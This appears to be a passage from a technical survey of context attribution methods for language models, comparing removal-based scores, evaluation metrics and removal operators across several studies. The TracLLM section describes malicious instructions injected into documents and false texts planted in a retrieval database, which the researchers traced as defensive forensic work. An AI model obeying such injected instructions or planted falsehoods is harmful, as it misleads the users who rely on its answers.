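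Shortening the prompt before testing can reverse a result. In the library prompt, passages A and B both date the opening of the station, and passage C says that the library opened three years before the station. The exact leave-one-out effects of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. Suppose the program keeps C and breaks the tie between A and B arbitrarily by keeping A. Deleting A from this shortened prompt loses the answer, so A now scores 1, although its correct score for the original prompt is 0.

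Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate text before computing leave-one-out effects, because deleting one of two copies would probably change nothing. This is sensible for finding influential content, but it too changes the complete prompt against which the effects are measured.

### Derivatives at the complete prompt

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* avoids most deletions by suppressing tokens gradually. It gives each token i a number w_i between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), which a modified attention mechanism uses to set how strongly the token is suppressed. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the original answer, where w is the vector of these numbers. Then φ(0) is the log-probability under the complete prompt, and φ(e_i) is the log-probability without token i, where e_i sets token i to 1 and all others to 0.

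A Taylor expansion predicts φ(e_i) from derivatives at the complete prompt:

φ(e_i) = φ(0) + first-order term + second-order term + …

The r-th term is the r-th derivative of φ with respect to token i's number, divided by r!. In Owen's multilinear extension, where a number is the probability that a factor is present, the score is linear in each factor's number and the first-order term would be enough. With partial suppression, by contrast, a half-suppressed token is present in every run at reduced strength, and the score can change nonlinearly with that strength, so the higher-order terms are needed.

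Derivatives at one point can predict a deletion only if the higher terms shrink quickly. The paper's stability condition requires this. Let T(r) be the table of all r-th-order coefficients, including those that mix different tokens, and let ‖T(r)‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. For every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1, the condition is

‖T(r)‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) should not grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, for example, the bound falls by a factor of four at each order, and stopping after N orders leaves an error of at most α(4) / (3 × 4^N). The condition also limits the coefficients of all tokens jointly, so only a limited number of tokens can have large higher-order terms.

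The algorithm first computes the gradient, which gives the first-order terms for all tokens at once. It then estimates the higher-order terms by differentiating the gradient further along random directions and averaging the results. It tests the tokens whose estimates look least reliable by actually deleting them.

The number of model calls needed to reach an error of ε (in units of α(4)) with a fixed chance of success is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, or to the number of tokens if that is smaller. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 0.01 takes about 215 calls, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, each call takes more computation than an ordinary run of the model because it computes several orders of derivatives.

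The researchers present their very small experiment as a proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and asked what color a new ceramic coating turns when heated. Deleting passage 7, which contained the answer, caused by far the largest drop. That passage had already stood out in the gradient, so the researchers measured its effect by direct deletion, kept it in the prompt, and applied the sketching method to the other eleven. In 128 trials with eight random directions each, the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method with the same budget. The size of the Taylor coefficients fell over the four orders tested.

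That is consistent with stability, but only when the decisive passage always stays in the prompt. The test does not show that derivatives could have predicted the effect of deleting passage 7. As the researchers note, direct deletion might also have been faster with twelve passages.

### Averages over the whole range

Computing Shapley values requires measurements at every subset size. Testers often estimate them by sampling random orders in which to add the factors to the prompt. Kernel SHAP (2017) instead fits a weighted linear model. It gives prompts with s of d factors a total weight proportional to 1/(s(d − s)). With 98 sentences as the factors, prompts that contain or lack exactly one sentence receive about a fifth of the total weight. Sampling subsets uniformly almost never produces such prompts.

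Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP with their uniform fit and found that the uniform fit identified sentences with larger effects, especially when few prompts were available. One likely reason is that a prompt with one sentence missing gives information only about that sentence. The result therefore concerns efficiency with few prompts, and doesn't show that Banzhaf values are a better measure of a sentence's effect than Shapley values.

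Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, questioned weighting all subset sizes equally. If a factor's effects at some sizes are mostly noise, giving those sizes full weight can make a less influential factor score higher than a more influential one. Their method tries several weightings and picks the one that does best on a performance measure. In their experiments, the measure was how quickly the model's original prediction returns as the highest-scoring features are added to an empty input. This measure favors weightings that work well in sparse subsets, and a different one could select different weights. Their tests used conventional machine-learning models, so they don't show which subset sizes are most informative for prompts.

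*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same choice to teams of AI agents, with the distribution over subsets as a setting that the tester must choose. Besides leave-one-out and Shapley values, it covers Owen values, which divide the agents into groups, and Myerson values, which account for which agents can communicate. A team of six agents has 64 subsets, while leave-one-out takes seven runs. On four benchmarks for planning, office work, web research and programming, leave-one-out identified the key agents as well as the methods that use many subsets, at a cost 2.2 to 11.9 times lower.

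That study aimed to find bottlenecks, meaning agents that the full team can't do without, and leave-one-out measures this directly. But two agents that can each do the other's job would both score near zero, so the result is no reason to prefer leave-one-out for identifying which agents can do the work.

### Groups instead of single factors

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of factors that act together in inputs with up to about a thousand factors. It describes the score as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each group. The term for a pair, for example, takes one sign when both members are present or both are absent, and the opposite sign when only one is present. SPEX assumes that only a few of these terms are large and finds them with a decoding algorithm from communications engineering. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the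 scores of randomly masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX.

These methods can detect patterns that don't show up in scores for individual passages. In Fried's example with four passages, every semivalue of every passage is zero, but four pairs have dividends of +1 or −1, and each of those pairs has a nonzero Fourier term.

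Fourier-based attribution methods draw masks from all subsets of the factors, but when there are many factors, nearly all subsets keep about half of them. The Fourier coefficient of a pair is one quarter of its Banzhaf interaction, which is the pair's average interaction when each of the other factors is kept with probability 1/2. A complete list of coefficients would reproduce every score, including those for the empty and complete prompts, but a shortened list may not. Suppose a method leaves out 100 terms of size 0.01. Over random masks, the typical error is √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. At the complete prompt, the omitted terms can all have the same sign, so the error can reach 1.

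### Searching with several scores

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the K texts that contributed most to an answer, for instance after an attacker has planted false information. It divides the context into groups of texts, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each of them in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single text. With 200 texts and K = 5, the last round compares at most ten texts, and the rest have already been removed from the prompt. As with AttriBoT's pruning, it computes the final scores on a much shorter context than the one the model originally received.

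The program can score groups by their single-text contribution (the probability of the answer when only that group is present), by leave-one-out effects or by estimated Shapley values. It can also run several of these methods, scale up the scores from any method that tends to produce small ones, and give each text its highest score.

Taking the maximum of a text's scores on sparse subsets and near-complete prompts works well for pure AND and OR cases, because each text scores high on one of the two. But the maximum doesn't show which case applies, and it can fail when both patterns occur together. In the library prompt, passages A and B score 0 on both, so their maximum is 0. Only a method that tests intermediate subsets, such as the Shapley value, can find them.

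Wang and colleagues also change the averaging for Shapley values so that the program can keep only the largest effects, for example the top 20%. They reason that a text's contribution is easiest to see when the texts it works with are already present. The three passages in the library prompt can be added in six orders. Passage A matters in one of them and passage C in four. If the program keeps only the largest effect out of the six, A, B and C all score 1. These scores are useful for listing every text that can play a part, but they don't show that the answer requires C and only one of A and B.

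Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if K is large enough and one of two conditions holds: the model gives the answer exactly when all of those texts are present, or exactly when at least one is. The library prompt meets neither condition.

Their experiments mostly resemble the case in which one text is enough. In one test, using Llama-3.1-8B, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document. In another, they planted five false texts per question in a database, and each could generally mislead the model alone. The table gives the share of flagged texts that were malicious, for documents from the MuSiQue dataset and questions from the Natural Questions (NQ) dataset.

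| Method | Repeated instruction (MuSiQue) | False texts (NQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ContextCite, 500 prompts | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Leave-one-out does poorly because four other copies usually remain when it deletes one. Single-text contribution does almost as well as TracLLM and took 4.2 seconds per document in the MuSiQue test, compared with about 404 for TracLLM. It would have much more trouble with an attack split across two texts, neither of which works alone. These rankings therefore depend heavily on how many copies the attacker plants.

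### Evaluation scores have a region too

Researchers often compare attribution methods without knowing which texts are responsible for the output, so they check how well the scores predict the effects of further deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure this in two ways.

The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring sentences from the complete prompt and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use k = 1, 3 and 5. With 98 sentences, deleting five still leaves 93, so the metric tests near-complete prompts.

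For k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out, which by definition finds the single deletion with the largest drop, but other methods can beat it for larger k. In the footbridge prompt reduced to zeros and ones, all three leave-one-out effects are 0, so a tester who must delete two passages might pick A and B, which would not remove the answer. C has the highest Banzhaf value, and deleting C with either A or B removes the answer.

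The linear datamodeling score tests subsets between the sparse and near-complete extremes. The tester draws random subsets of the sentences and, for each subset, adds up the method's scores for the sentences present. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities of the answer. When a fair coin toss decides whether to include each sentence, a method that learned from subsets drawn the same way has an advantage.

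Over the library prompt's eight subsets, this advantage is a rank correlation of 0.86 for the Banzhaf values versus 0.77 for the leave-one-out effects. The leave-one-out effects exactly measure what happens when one passage is removed from the full prompt. They score lower because the test includes subsets in which A or B may be the only passage that dates the station.

Liu and colleagues instead compute exact leave-one-out effects for a large model, mark the sentences with unusually large effects, and check how highly each method ranks them. By this standard, AttriBoT matched ContextCite with far less compute. This is good evidence that AttriBoT can substitute for exact leave-one-out, but it doesn't show much about how well ContextCite estimates Banzhaf values. Neither the top-k drop with small k nor the linear datamodeling score tests prompts with only one or two sentences, so a method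 could do well on both and still be wrong about the effect of each sentence alone.

The table lists the methods roughly from the sparse end to the complete end, with those that combine several regions in between.

| Method | Subsets tested | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | One factor at a time | The answer is likely when only this factor is present |
| ContextCite | Random subsets, about half full | The factor helps on average over all subsets (a shrunken Banzhaf value) |
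| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Masks over all subsets, mostly about half full | The group has a joint effect when other factors are present half the time |
| Sampled Shapley values and Kernel SHAP | All subset sizes | The factor helps on average, with equal weight on each size |
| WeightedSHAP | All subset sizes, with weights chosen from data | The factor helps at the sizes that the chosen performance measure favors |
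| TracLLM | Groups of texts, in a context that shrinks each round | The text matters by at least one of the scores, once the program has removed most other texts |
| AttriBoT with pruning | Single deletions from a shortened prompt | The answer depends on the factor when the discarded text is absent |
| Sketching algorithm | Derivatives at the complete prompt and a few single deletions | The estimated leave-one-out effect is large, if the stability condition holds |
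| Exact leave-one-out | The complete prompt minus one factor | The answer depends on the factor when everything else is present |

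## When does removing evidence change the task?

Every removal score measures how the model's behavior differs between two prompts. That difference is easy to attribute to the missing factors only if the task is the same in both. When the footbridge prompt includes all three passages, the task is to find the answer by reading them. When all three are removed, the question is still what year the Harnby footbridge opened, but nobody could work out the answer from the prompt, so v(∅) only measures how likely the model is to guess "1931".

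### Four ways the task can change

Removing evidence changes the task most simply when it makes the question unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) defined a task for its human participants as having no definitive answer if the context lacks information, or if the question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. A model given such a prompt can guess or abstain (decline to answer), and the choice greatly affects the scores.

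Suppose a second model matches the first on every footbridge prompt except the bare task frame. There it usually replies that it can't tell, so the probability of "1931" is 0.0001 instead of 0.05. Passage A contains no year, but its single-addition effect rises from 0 to ln(0.05 / 0.0001), or 6.21, only because adding it turns an abstention into a guess. Each passage's Shapley value rises by a third of 6.21, or 2.07, while the leave-one-out effects stay the same.

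A model can also switch from reading to recall. If a tester deletes a passage saying that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, most models will still give the year from parametric memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. When both contained the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. When the researchers paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages, the classifiers attributed 92% to memory. These figures are estimates, because the classifiers did worse when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. They suggest that a model can use a passage and still give the same answer without it.

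Sometimes deleting a specification leaves a different but well-formed problem. Suppose a contract gives the buyer ten days to pay, and a separate clause defines "days" as working days. For an invoice dated Monday 1 June, the deadline is 15 June. Without the definition, a model would reasonably answer 11 June. That answer is correct for the text the model received and involves no guessing or recall.

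The remaining text can also refer to something the tester deleted. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The school opened in 1920. The town hall opened in 1929. The footbridge followed two years later." If the tester deletes only the second sentence, the third unintentionally changes meaning, and the footbridge seems to have opened in 1922 instead of 1931.

### A jigsaw puzzle without its numbers

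In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models can predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. They found the true effects by running the model on the changed prompts. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours a girl and her mother would need to do a 360-piece jigsaw together if the girl places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. The answer is 360 / 6 = 60 minutes, or 1 hour. The prompt ends with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one. The model ignored this instruction and answered 1 in all five samples.

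The researchers then removed one component at a time and took five new samples. The flip rate is the share of new answers that differ from the original.

| Component removed | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Conversion to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to report a smaller value | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

The quantities are necessary for the calculation, even though these rates would make them look almost irrelevant if read as importance scores. Zeng and colleagues explain that without the quantities, the model falls back on small, generic numbers of hours. Four of its five guesses happened to match the original answer.

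Changing the puzzle size shows how much the flip rate depends on luck. With 720 pieces, the original answer would have been 2 hours. Removing the quantities leaves the same prompt whatever the jigsaw's size, so the same five guesses would give a flip rate of 0.80. With 3,600 pieces, the original answer would have been 10 hours and the flip rate 1.00. The model needs the quantities equally in all three versions, and the flip rate varies only because 1 is a more common guess than 2 or 10.

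Removing the conversion to hours leaves a solvable problem whose natural answer is in minutes. Four of the five answers were 60, the same length of time as before. If the tester counts 60 minutes and 1 hour as the same answer, only the fifth answer, 30, differs, and the flip rate drops from 1.00 to 0.20, the same as the rate for removing the quantities. Zeng and colleagues were interested in the numeric value of the answer, so a rate of 1.00 is right for their purpose, but it doesn't show that the conversion contributed more to the solution than the numbers did. In their benchmark, a smaller model splits each prompt into components, and here the split made the unit removable. A tester who kept the whole question in the task frame would not have removed the unit.

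The zero for the instruction is easier to interpret, because the jigsaw problem is complete with or without it. But with only five samples, a component that changed the answer 45% of the time would still leave all five unchanged in about one test in 20. The instruction may also matter in other versions of the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues removed the conversion, a single answer of 30 appeared, which they attribute to the model following the instruction.

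### One missing example in a translation puzzle

The jigsaw prompt is obviously missing something. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, studied deletions that are harder to notice. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, where solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples with English translations, then translate new sentences. The researchers made two shortened versions of each puzzle, which had 16 examples on average. One version left out a random example, and the other left out the example whose removal did the most damage.

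The most damaging example to remove is the one with the highest Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that need a word found in no other example. A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, only one of the six examples contains *hoti* ("is"), and two of the eight questions need it.

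Three models were tested on the complete and shortened puzzles in March 2026. They were told to rely only on the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve. The table shows the number of puzzles on which each model abstained or gave no output. The number in parentheses is how many of those puzzles the model had answered in complete form. The score is the average share of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as zero.

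| Model | Abstentions, complete | Abstentions, random deletion | Abstentions, most damaging deletion | Score, complete | Score, most damaging deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 (10) | 15 (11) | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 (0) | 4 (2) | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini almost never abstained because of a deletion. Claude did so more often, but about as often after random deletions, many of which removed nothing essential. The models could sometimes recognize the damage when they saw both versions. When GPT-5.4 saw each original puzzle with its answers and the version with the most damaging deletion, it judged that 23 of the 53 deletions had made the original solution invalid. When it was asked to solve these shortened puzzles, it abstained on just one, and it had also abstained on the complete version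 of that puzzle.

The small drops in score are partly expected, because a removal may affect only some of a puzzle's questions. Losing *hoti* affects two of the eight Pali questions, so it should lower the score by 0.25 at most. Gemini's results on 21 puzzles are harder to explain, because it scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. In seven of them it scored higher, and on a Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

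Majmudar and Filatova list several possible explanations, including memory of the published puzzles, knowledge of the languages and inferences their word count doesn't capture. The Pali puzzle allows such an inference. One of the two affected questions asks for the English translation of a sentence containing *hoti*. A solver can work out the other words (king, village and god) from the examples and a supplied word list, guess that *hoti* means "is", and use it in the other question. Gemini scored 0.88, or seven out of eight, before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the affected questions correctly. It could have done this without having learned any Pali in training.

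The models scored between 0.15 and 0.27 with no examples, so some of their correct answers must still come from memory or guesswork. A score that stays the same after a deletion could therefore come from deduction, an informed guess or memory, and this experiment can't show which.

### Deleting the evidence a model cites

In fact-checking, the right response to missing evidence is clearer, because "not enough information" is one of the possible verdicts. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked them to decide whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information, and to cite the sentences they had used. A program then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. Each claim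 in the test was supported or refuted by its full set of sentences. If the first round removes all the relevant evidence, a model that judges only by the evidence should switch to "not enough information" at once.

Let a₀ be the share of claims the model labels correctly at the start, and aᵣ the share to which it still gives the original correct label after r rounds. The study uses three measures:

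- Immediate sensitivity is 1 − a₁/a₀, the proportion of the initial accuracy lost after the first round.
- End-state retention is 1 − a₄/a₀, the proportion lost by the last round. Despite the name, a low value means that the verdicts persist.
- Ideal offset is 1 minus the average of a₁ to a₄. It takes all four rounds into account, and a value near 100% is ideal.

These are the results in percent on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The first four rows are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. The last two are versions of Llama that Deng and colleagues trained further.

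| Model | Initial accuracy | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama, ordinary training | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama, trained with evidence removed | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

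The original Llama still gave the correct verdict on about 47% of claims after one round and about 27% after four. Deng and colleagues interpret this as reliance on parametric memory. But Llama may also have kept its verdict because another sentence supported it, and they acknowledge that FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence. The results for Gemini fit the second explanation better. Gemini lost three quarters of its accuracy in the first round and nearly all of it by the fourth. If it had been answering from memory after the first round, deleting more sentences should have made little difference.

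The researchers also tested whether deleting evidence shifts the model toward recall. They recorded Llama's internal state as it checked a claim from memory, with no document, and measured whether deleting evidence moved the state in that direction. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the similarity between the two directions rose from 0.427 to 0.456 over the rounds, where 1 would mean the same direction. Part of this small increase could be due to the prompt getting shorter, since the memory prompt had no document sentences. But the version trained with evidence removed stayed at about 0.43, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation.

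The two retrained versions show most clearly that a removal score can reflect more than the importance of evidence. Both started from the same Llama model and reached about 96% accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained the first only on claims with their evidence present, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer. They trained the second on those claims plus copies with the evidence deleted, for which the correct answer was "not enough information". Immediate sensitivity was 11% in the first and 99% in the second. Much of this difference probably comes from what each model learned to do when evidence is missing. The scores therefore don't establish that the evidence mattered nine times as much to the second model, and they are a poor measure of how either model uses evidence that is present.

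### From abstract to title to identifier

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) removed biomedical text in larger steps, using 250 randomized cancer trials from seven medical journals. Three models had to say whether each trial met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure. They had to answer "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE" and could not abstain. In some prompts, the researchers edited the abstract to reverse the reported result and counted the reversed result as correct.

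| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract with reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A model can read the result in the abstract, but most titles don't include it. To reverse the results, the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles. A model that read the outcome from those 13 titles and called every other trial positive would have an accuracy of about 0.61. The models did much better than that, so they must have used weaker clues in the titles or remembered some of the trials instead of reading a reported result.

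The DOI is a string of characters that identifies a publication. Windisch and colleagues describe the task as "essentially impossible" from the DOI alone, apart from a slight tendency of leading journals to publish positive trials. The models couldn't abstain, so they guessed, and they differed in how often they wrongly chose "POSITIVE". GPT-5.2 labelled 45% of the negative trials positive, compared with 25% for Gemini. Always answering "POSITIVE" would give an accuracy of 0.58, not far below what the models achieved. However, the models did distinguish the two groups to some extent. Averaging their accuracy on positive and negative trials gives 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a constant answer, which gets every negative trial wrong. The DOI therefore carries some information, perhaps because the models had memorized the trial or because the DOI reveals the journal.

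A small loss in accuracy after deletion is hard to interpret. Deleting the abstract lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 0.08, but when the abstract was present with its result reversed, Gemini followed the reversed result in 98% of its valid answers. So the result stated in the abstract largely determines the answer when Gemini can see it. Deleting the abstract changes the task to predicting the result from the title, and the small loss shows how well Gemini can do that.

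### How the risk changes with the number of factors left

Sparser prompts are usually more likely to pose a different task, because they are missing more of what the question requires. Suppose a question depends on three facts, each found in one factor, and the tester keeps every factor with probability q. All three facts survive with probability q³, which is 0.73 at q = 0.9, 0.13 at q = 0.5 and 0.03 at q = 0.3. (Copies of a fact raise these figures.)

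Removing more context also removes descriptions of the task. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) had a model propose conjectures and compared them with 61 known theorems. The context for each theorem had six components, and the model received all six, five, or only one. With only one component, many conjectures could be reasonable, so a low score may just mean that the model proposed a reasonable conjecture other than the known theorem.

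*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) removed context in eight steps to see how much Claude Opus 5 could infer about a research task when it had to build a simple predictive model. With the full paper and data, the median score was 0.88. Removing text from the paper lowered the score only to 0.82, while also reducing the training data lowered it to 0.62. The experiment was designed to test the extra inference the model makes when context is missing, but in an attribution test that inference would be mixed in with the effect of the removed factors.

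References to missing text follow a different pattern. A reference is left hanging when the sentence that contains it stays and the sentence it refers to goes. This has probability q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2, where it reaches 25%. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so its prompts are the most exposed to this problem. The bare task frame has no factors left to contain such references. (Removal can also produce text unlike anything in training, which is a separate statistical problem.)

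Deleting one factor from an otherwise complete prompt is enough to change the task if the factor is the only source of a necessary fact, if it defines a term or unit in the question, or if another sentence refers to it. When a necessary fact is missing, a leave-one-out test should find a drop in the score. The test misleads when the model still gives the same answer by guessing or from memory, or when the deletion changes what the question means.

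### When real prompts are incomplete

Some prompts are incomplete in ordinary use. Search tools miss documents, users paste half a contract, and a reviewer may want to screen trials by title. Developers need to know how a model behaves when evidence is missing, even if the task has changed. Windisch and colleagues measured title-only accuracies of 0.79 to 0.88, which are relevant to someone who plans to screen by title but don't show how the models use abstracts.

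For this purpose, the tester should remove what is likely to be missing in use and judge each answer by what the shortened prompt justifies. The log-probability of the original answer is a poor guide, because it is highest when the model confidently repeats an answer that the prompt no longer supports. In the jigsaw example, a developer would want to know that the model still answers "1 hour" when the prompt gives neither the size of the jigsaw nor the speed of the players. The flip rate of 0.20 does not reflect this fault, because the unsupported answer is the same as the original one.

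## How can evidence be removed while the question stays the same?

If a fact has only one source, removing that source by any method makes the question unanswerable. Depending on the method, removal can also cause changes unrelated to the missing fact, such as shifting the remaining text, breaking a reference or inserting a symbol that never appeared in the model's training.

### Six ways to take out one sentence

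In the footbridge prompt, passage A says the footbridge opened two years after the town hall, passage B says "The town hall opened in 1929", and passage C is the guidebook that gives 1931. Suppose a tester wants to know how much passage B contributes to the answer "1931".

| Operator | What the model receives in place of B | Question the comparison answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, so C follows directly after A | What would the model do if B had never been in the prompt? | Later text moves forward, and references to B break |
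| Placeholder or mask token | "(passage removed)", or one special token per word | What would it do if it could see that something was missing? | The token may be unfamiliar, or the notice may invite the model to abstain |
| Blocked attention | B's tokens, which no other token can read | What would it do if B kept its space but had no content? | References to B break, and an incomplete block lets information through |
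| Continuous down-weighting | B's tokens, with reduced influence | How much does a partial weakening of B matter? | No real text corresponds to a half-present sentence |
| Neutral filler | "The town hall has a slate roof." | Does the date matter, compared with another sentence about the hall? | The filler may carry information of its own |
| Matched alternative | "The town hall opened in 1934." | Does the answer change with the date in B? | The new date is new evidence and may contradict other passages |

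Deleting a passage leaves the model with ordinary text, but everything after the passage moves to an earlier position. Language models use the positions of tokens to compute how strongly one affects another, so deleting a long passage can change the score slightly even if the passage was irrelevant. If the prompt numbers its passages, the tester also has to decide whether to renumber the rest.

A readable placeholder keeps the layout, but the model can infer from it that text is missing. After a plain deletion, the model might guess a year, while "(passage removed)" could lead it to reply that it can't answer without the missing passage. The placeholder is therefore a good test for a tool that will notify the model when a document fails to load, but a poorer way to estimate what passage B contributed.

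Replacing evidence with neutral filler keeps later text in place, but it's hard to be sure that a filler is neutral. For example, a filler sentence that mentions a slate roof might suggest an old building, and so an early date. Trying several fillers gives some idea of how much the choice of filler matters.

Replacing a passage with a matched alternative measures a different effect from removing it. In the invented figures used so far, the probability of "1931" is 0.20 when the prompt contains only passages A and B, and 0.05 with A alone, so deleting B lowers the log-probability by 1.39. Changing the date in B to 1934 might lower the probability to 0.02, a log-probability drop of 2.30. The extra 0.92 comes from the new date, which supports a different answer.

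In return, the tester can check a specific prediction. If the model uses passage B, its answer should change to 1936, which the model is unlikely to produce by guessing or from parametric memory.

If passage C is also present, the edited prompt contradicts itself, because A and B imply 1936 while the guidebook still gives 1931. The test then shows which source the model follows in a conflict that the original prompt didn't contain. The tester can change the guidebook's date to match, as Abbas and colleagues did when they replaced a value throughout the passages, but then the test measures the combined effect of changing both dates and no longer isolates passage B.

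### Blocking and weakening attention

The two attention-based operators work inside the model without changing the text. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the network scores every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' information. Blocking a token sets its weight to zero.

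*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* shows that blocking a token completely in every layer has exactly the same effect on the rest of the network as deleting it and keeping all other tokens at their old positions. Blocked attention avoids the shift in position, but it breaks references just as deletion does. The block also has to cover the whole network, because if the tester blocks passage B only when the model reads the final question, passage C's tokens may already have picked up information from B. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't give.

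For continuous down-weighting, the same paper builds its suppression numbers w_j (0 for present, 1 for removed) into the attention weights. If a_j is the attention score of token j, its weight is

(1 − w_j) e^(a_j) / Σ (1 − w_k) e^(a_k)

where the sum runs over all tokens k that the model can attend to. Suppose passage B's tokens receive half of the attention at some point. Setting w to 0.5 for all of them reduces their share to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, because the remaining tokens still count in full.

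The researchers note that there is no consensus on how to implement such down-weights, and the choice matters. A tester could instead multiply the score a_j by (1 − w_j). At w_j = 1, the score would be 0, and the token would still contribute e^0 = 1 to the sum. A token with an original score of −2 would contribute about seven times as much as before instead of disappearing.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AtMan, a method that alters attention scores before the network turns them into attention weights. Using 350 questions and Llama-3.1-8B, they checked how highly AtMan ranked the words of the answer within the context. It scored 0.32, compared with 0.11 for random rankings and 0.60 for their own method, which reads attention weights without removing anything. AtMan was also poor at predicting what would happen when they removed many tokens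 in order of importance. This may be because weakening one token of a name or date leaves the rest readable.

### The out-of-distribution problem

Removing evidence often creates out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that don't come from the same distribution as the model's training data. A common objection, which Sara Hooker and colleagues made in a paper on image classifiers, is that a drop in accuracy could then come from the lost information or from the input being unlike the training data.

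Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this objection is too weak. For a particular trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the prediction changed. A model for which the altered input was normal would have been trained differently, so it would be a different model.

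Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data about which features count as evidence. But the training data don't determine how a model responds to a kind of input it has never encountered, so its response depends largely on the network's random starting values, the order of the training examples and the developer's settings. They call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, because the explanations convey something other than what people expect.

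Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with a mask token, which never appears in training. Suppose the classifier gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 0.50, the importance of "great" is the difference, 0.45. If a second classifier agrees with the first on every real word but gives the mask token 0.90, the importance is only 0.05.

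Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training as a remedy. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The model then also learns to handle shortened inputs.

They tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, small language models from 2018 and 2019 that they trained to classify text. They first removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with five operators and used accuracy to judge how normal the resulting input was for the model. Blocked attention and the mask token gave the highest accuracy. Deletion was up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocked attention, and replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token. The fifth operator, which filled the gaps with words sampled from a language model and averaged the predictions, was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best.

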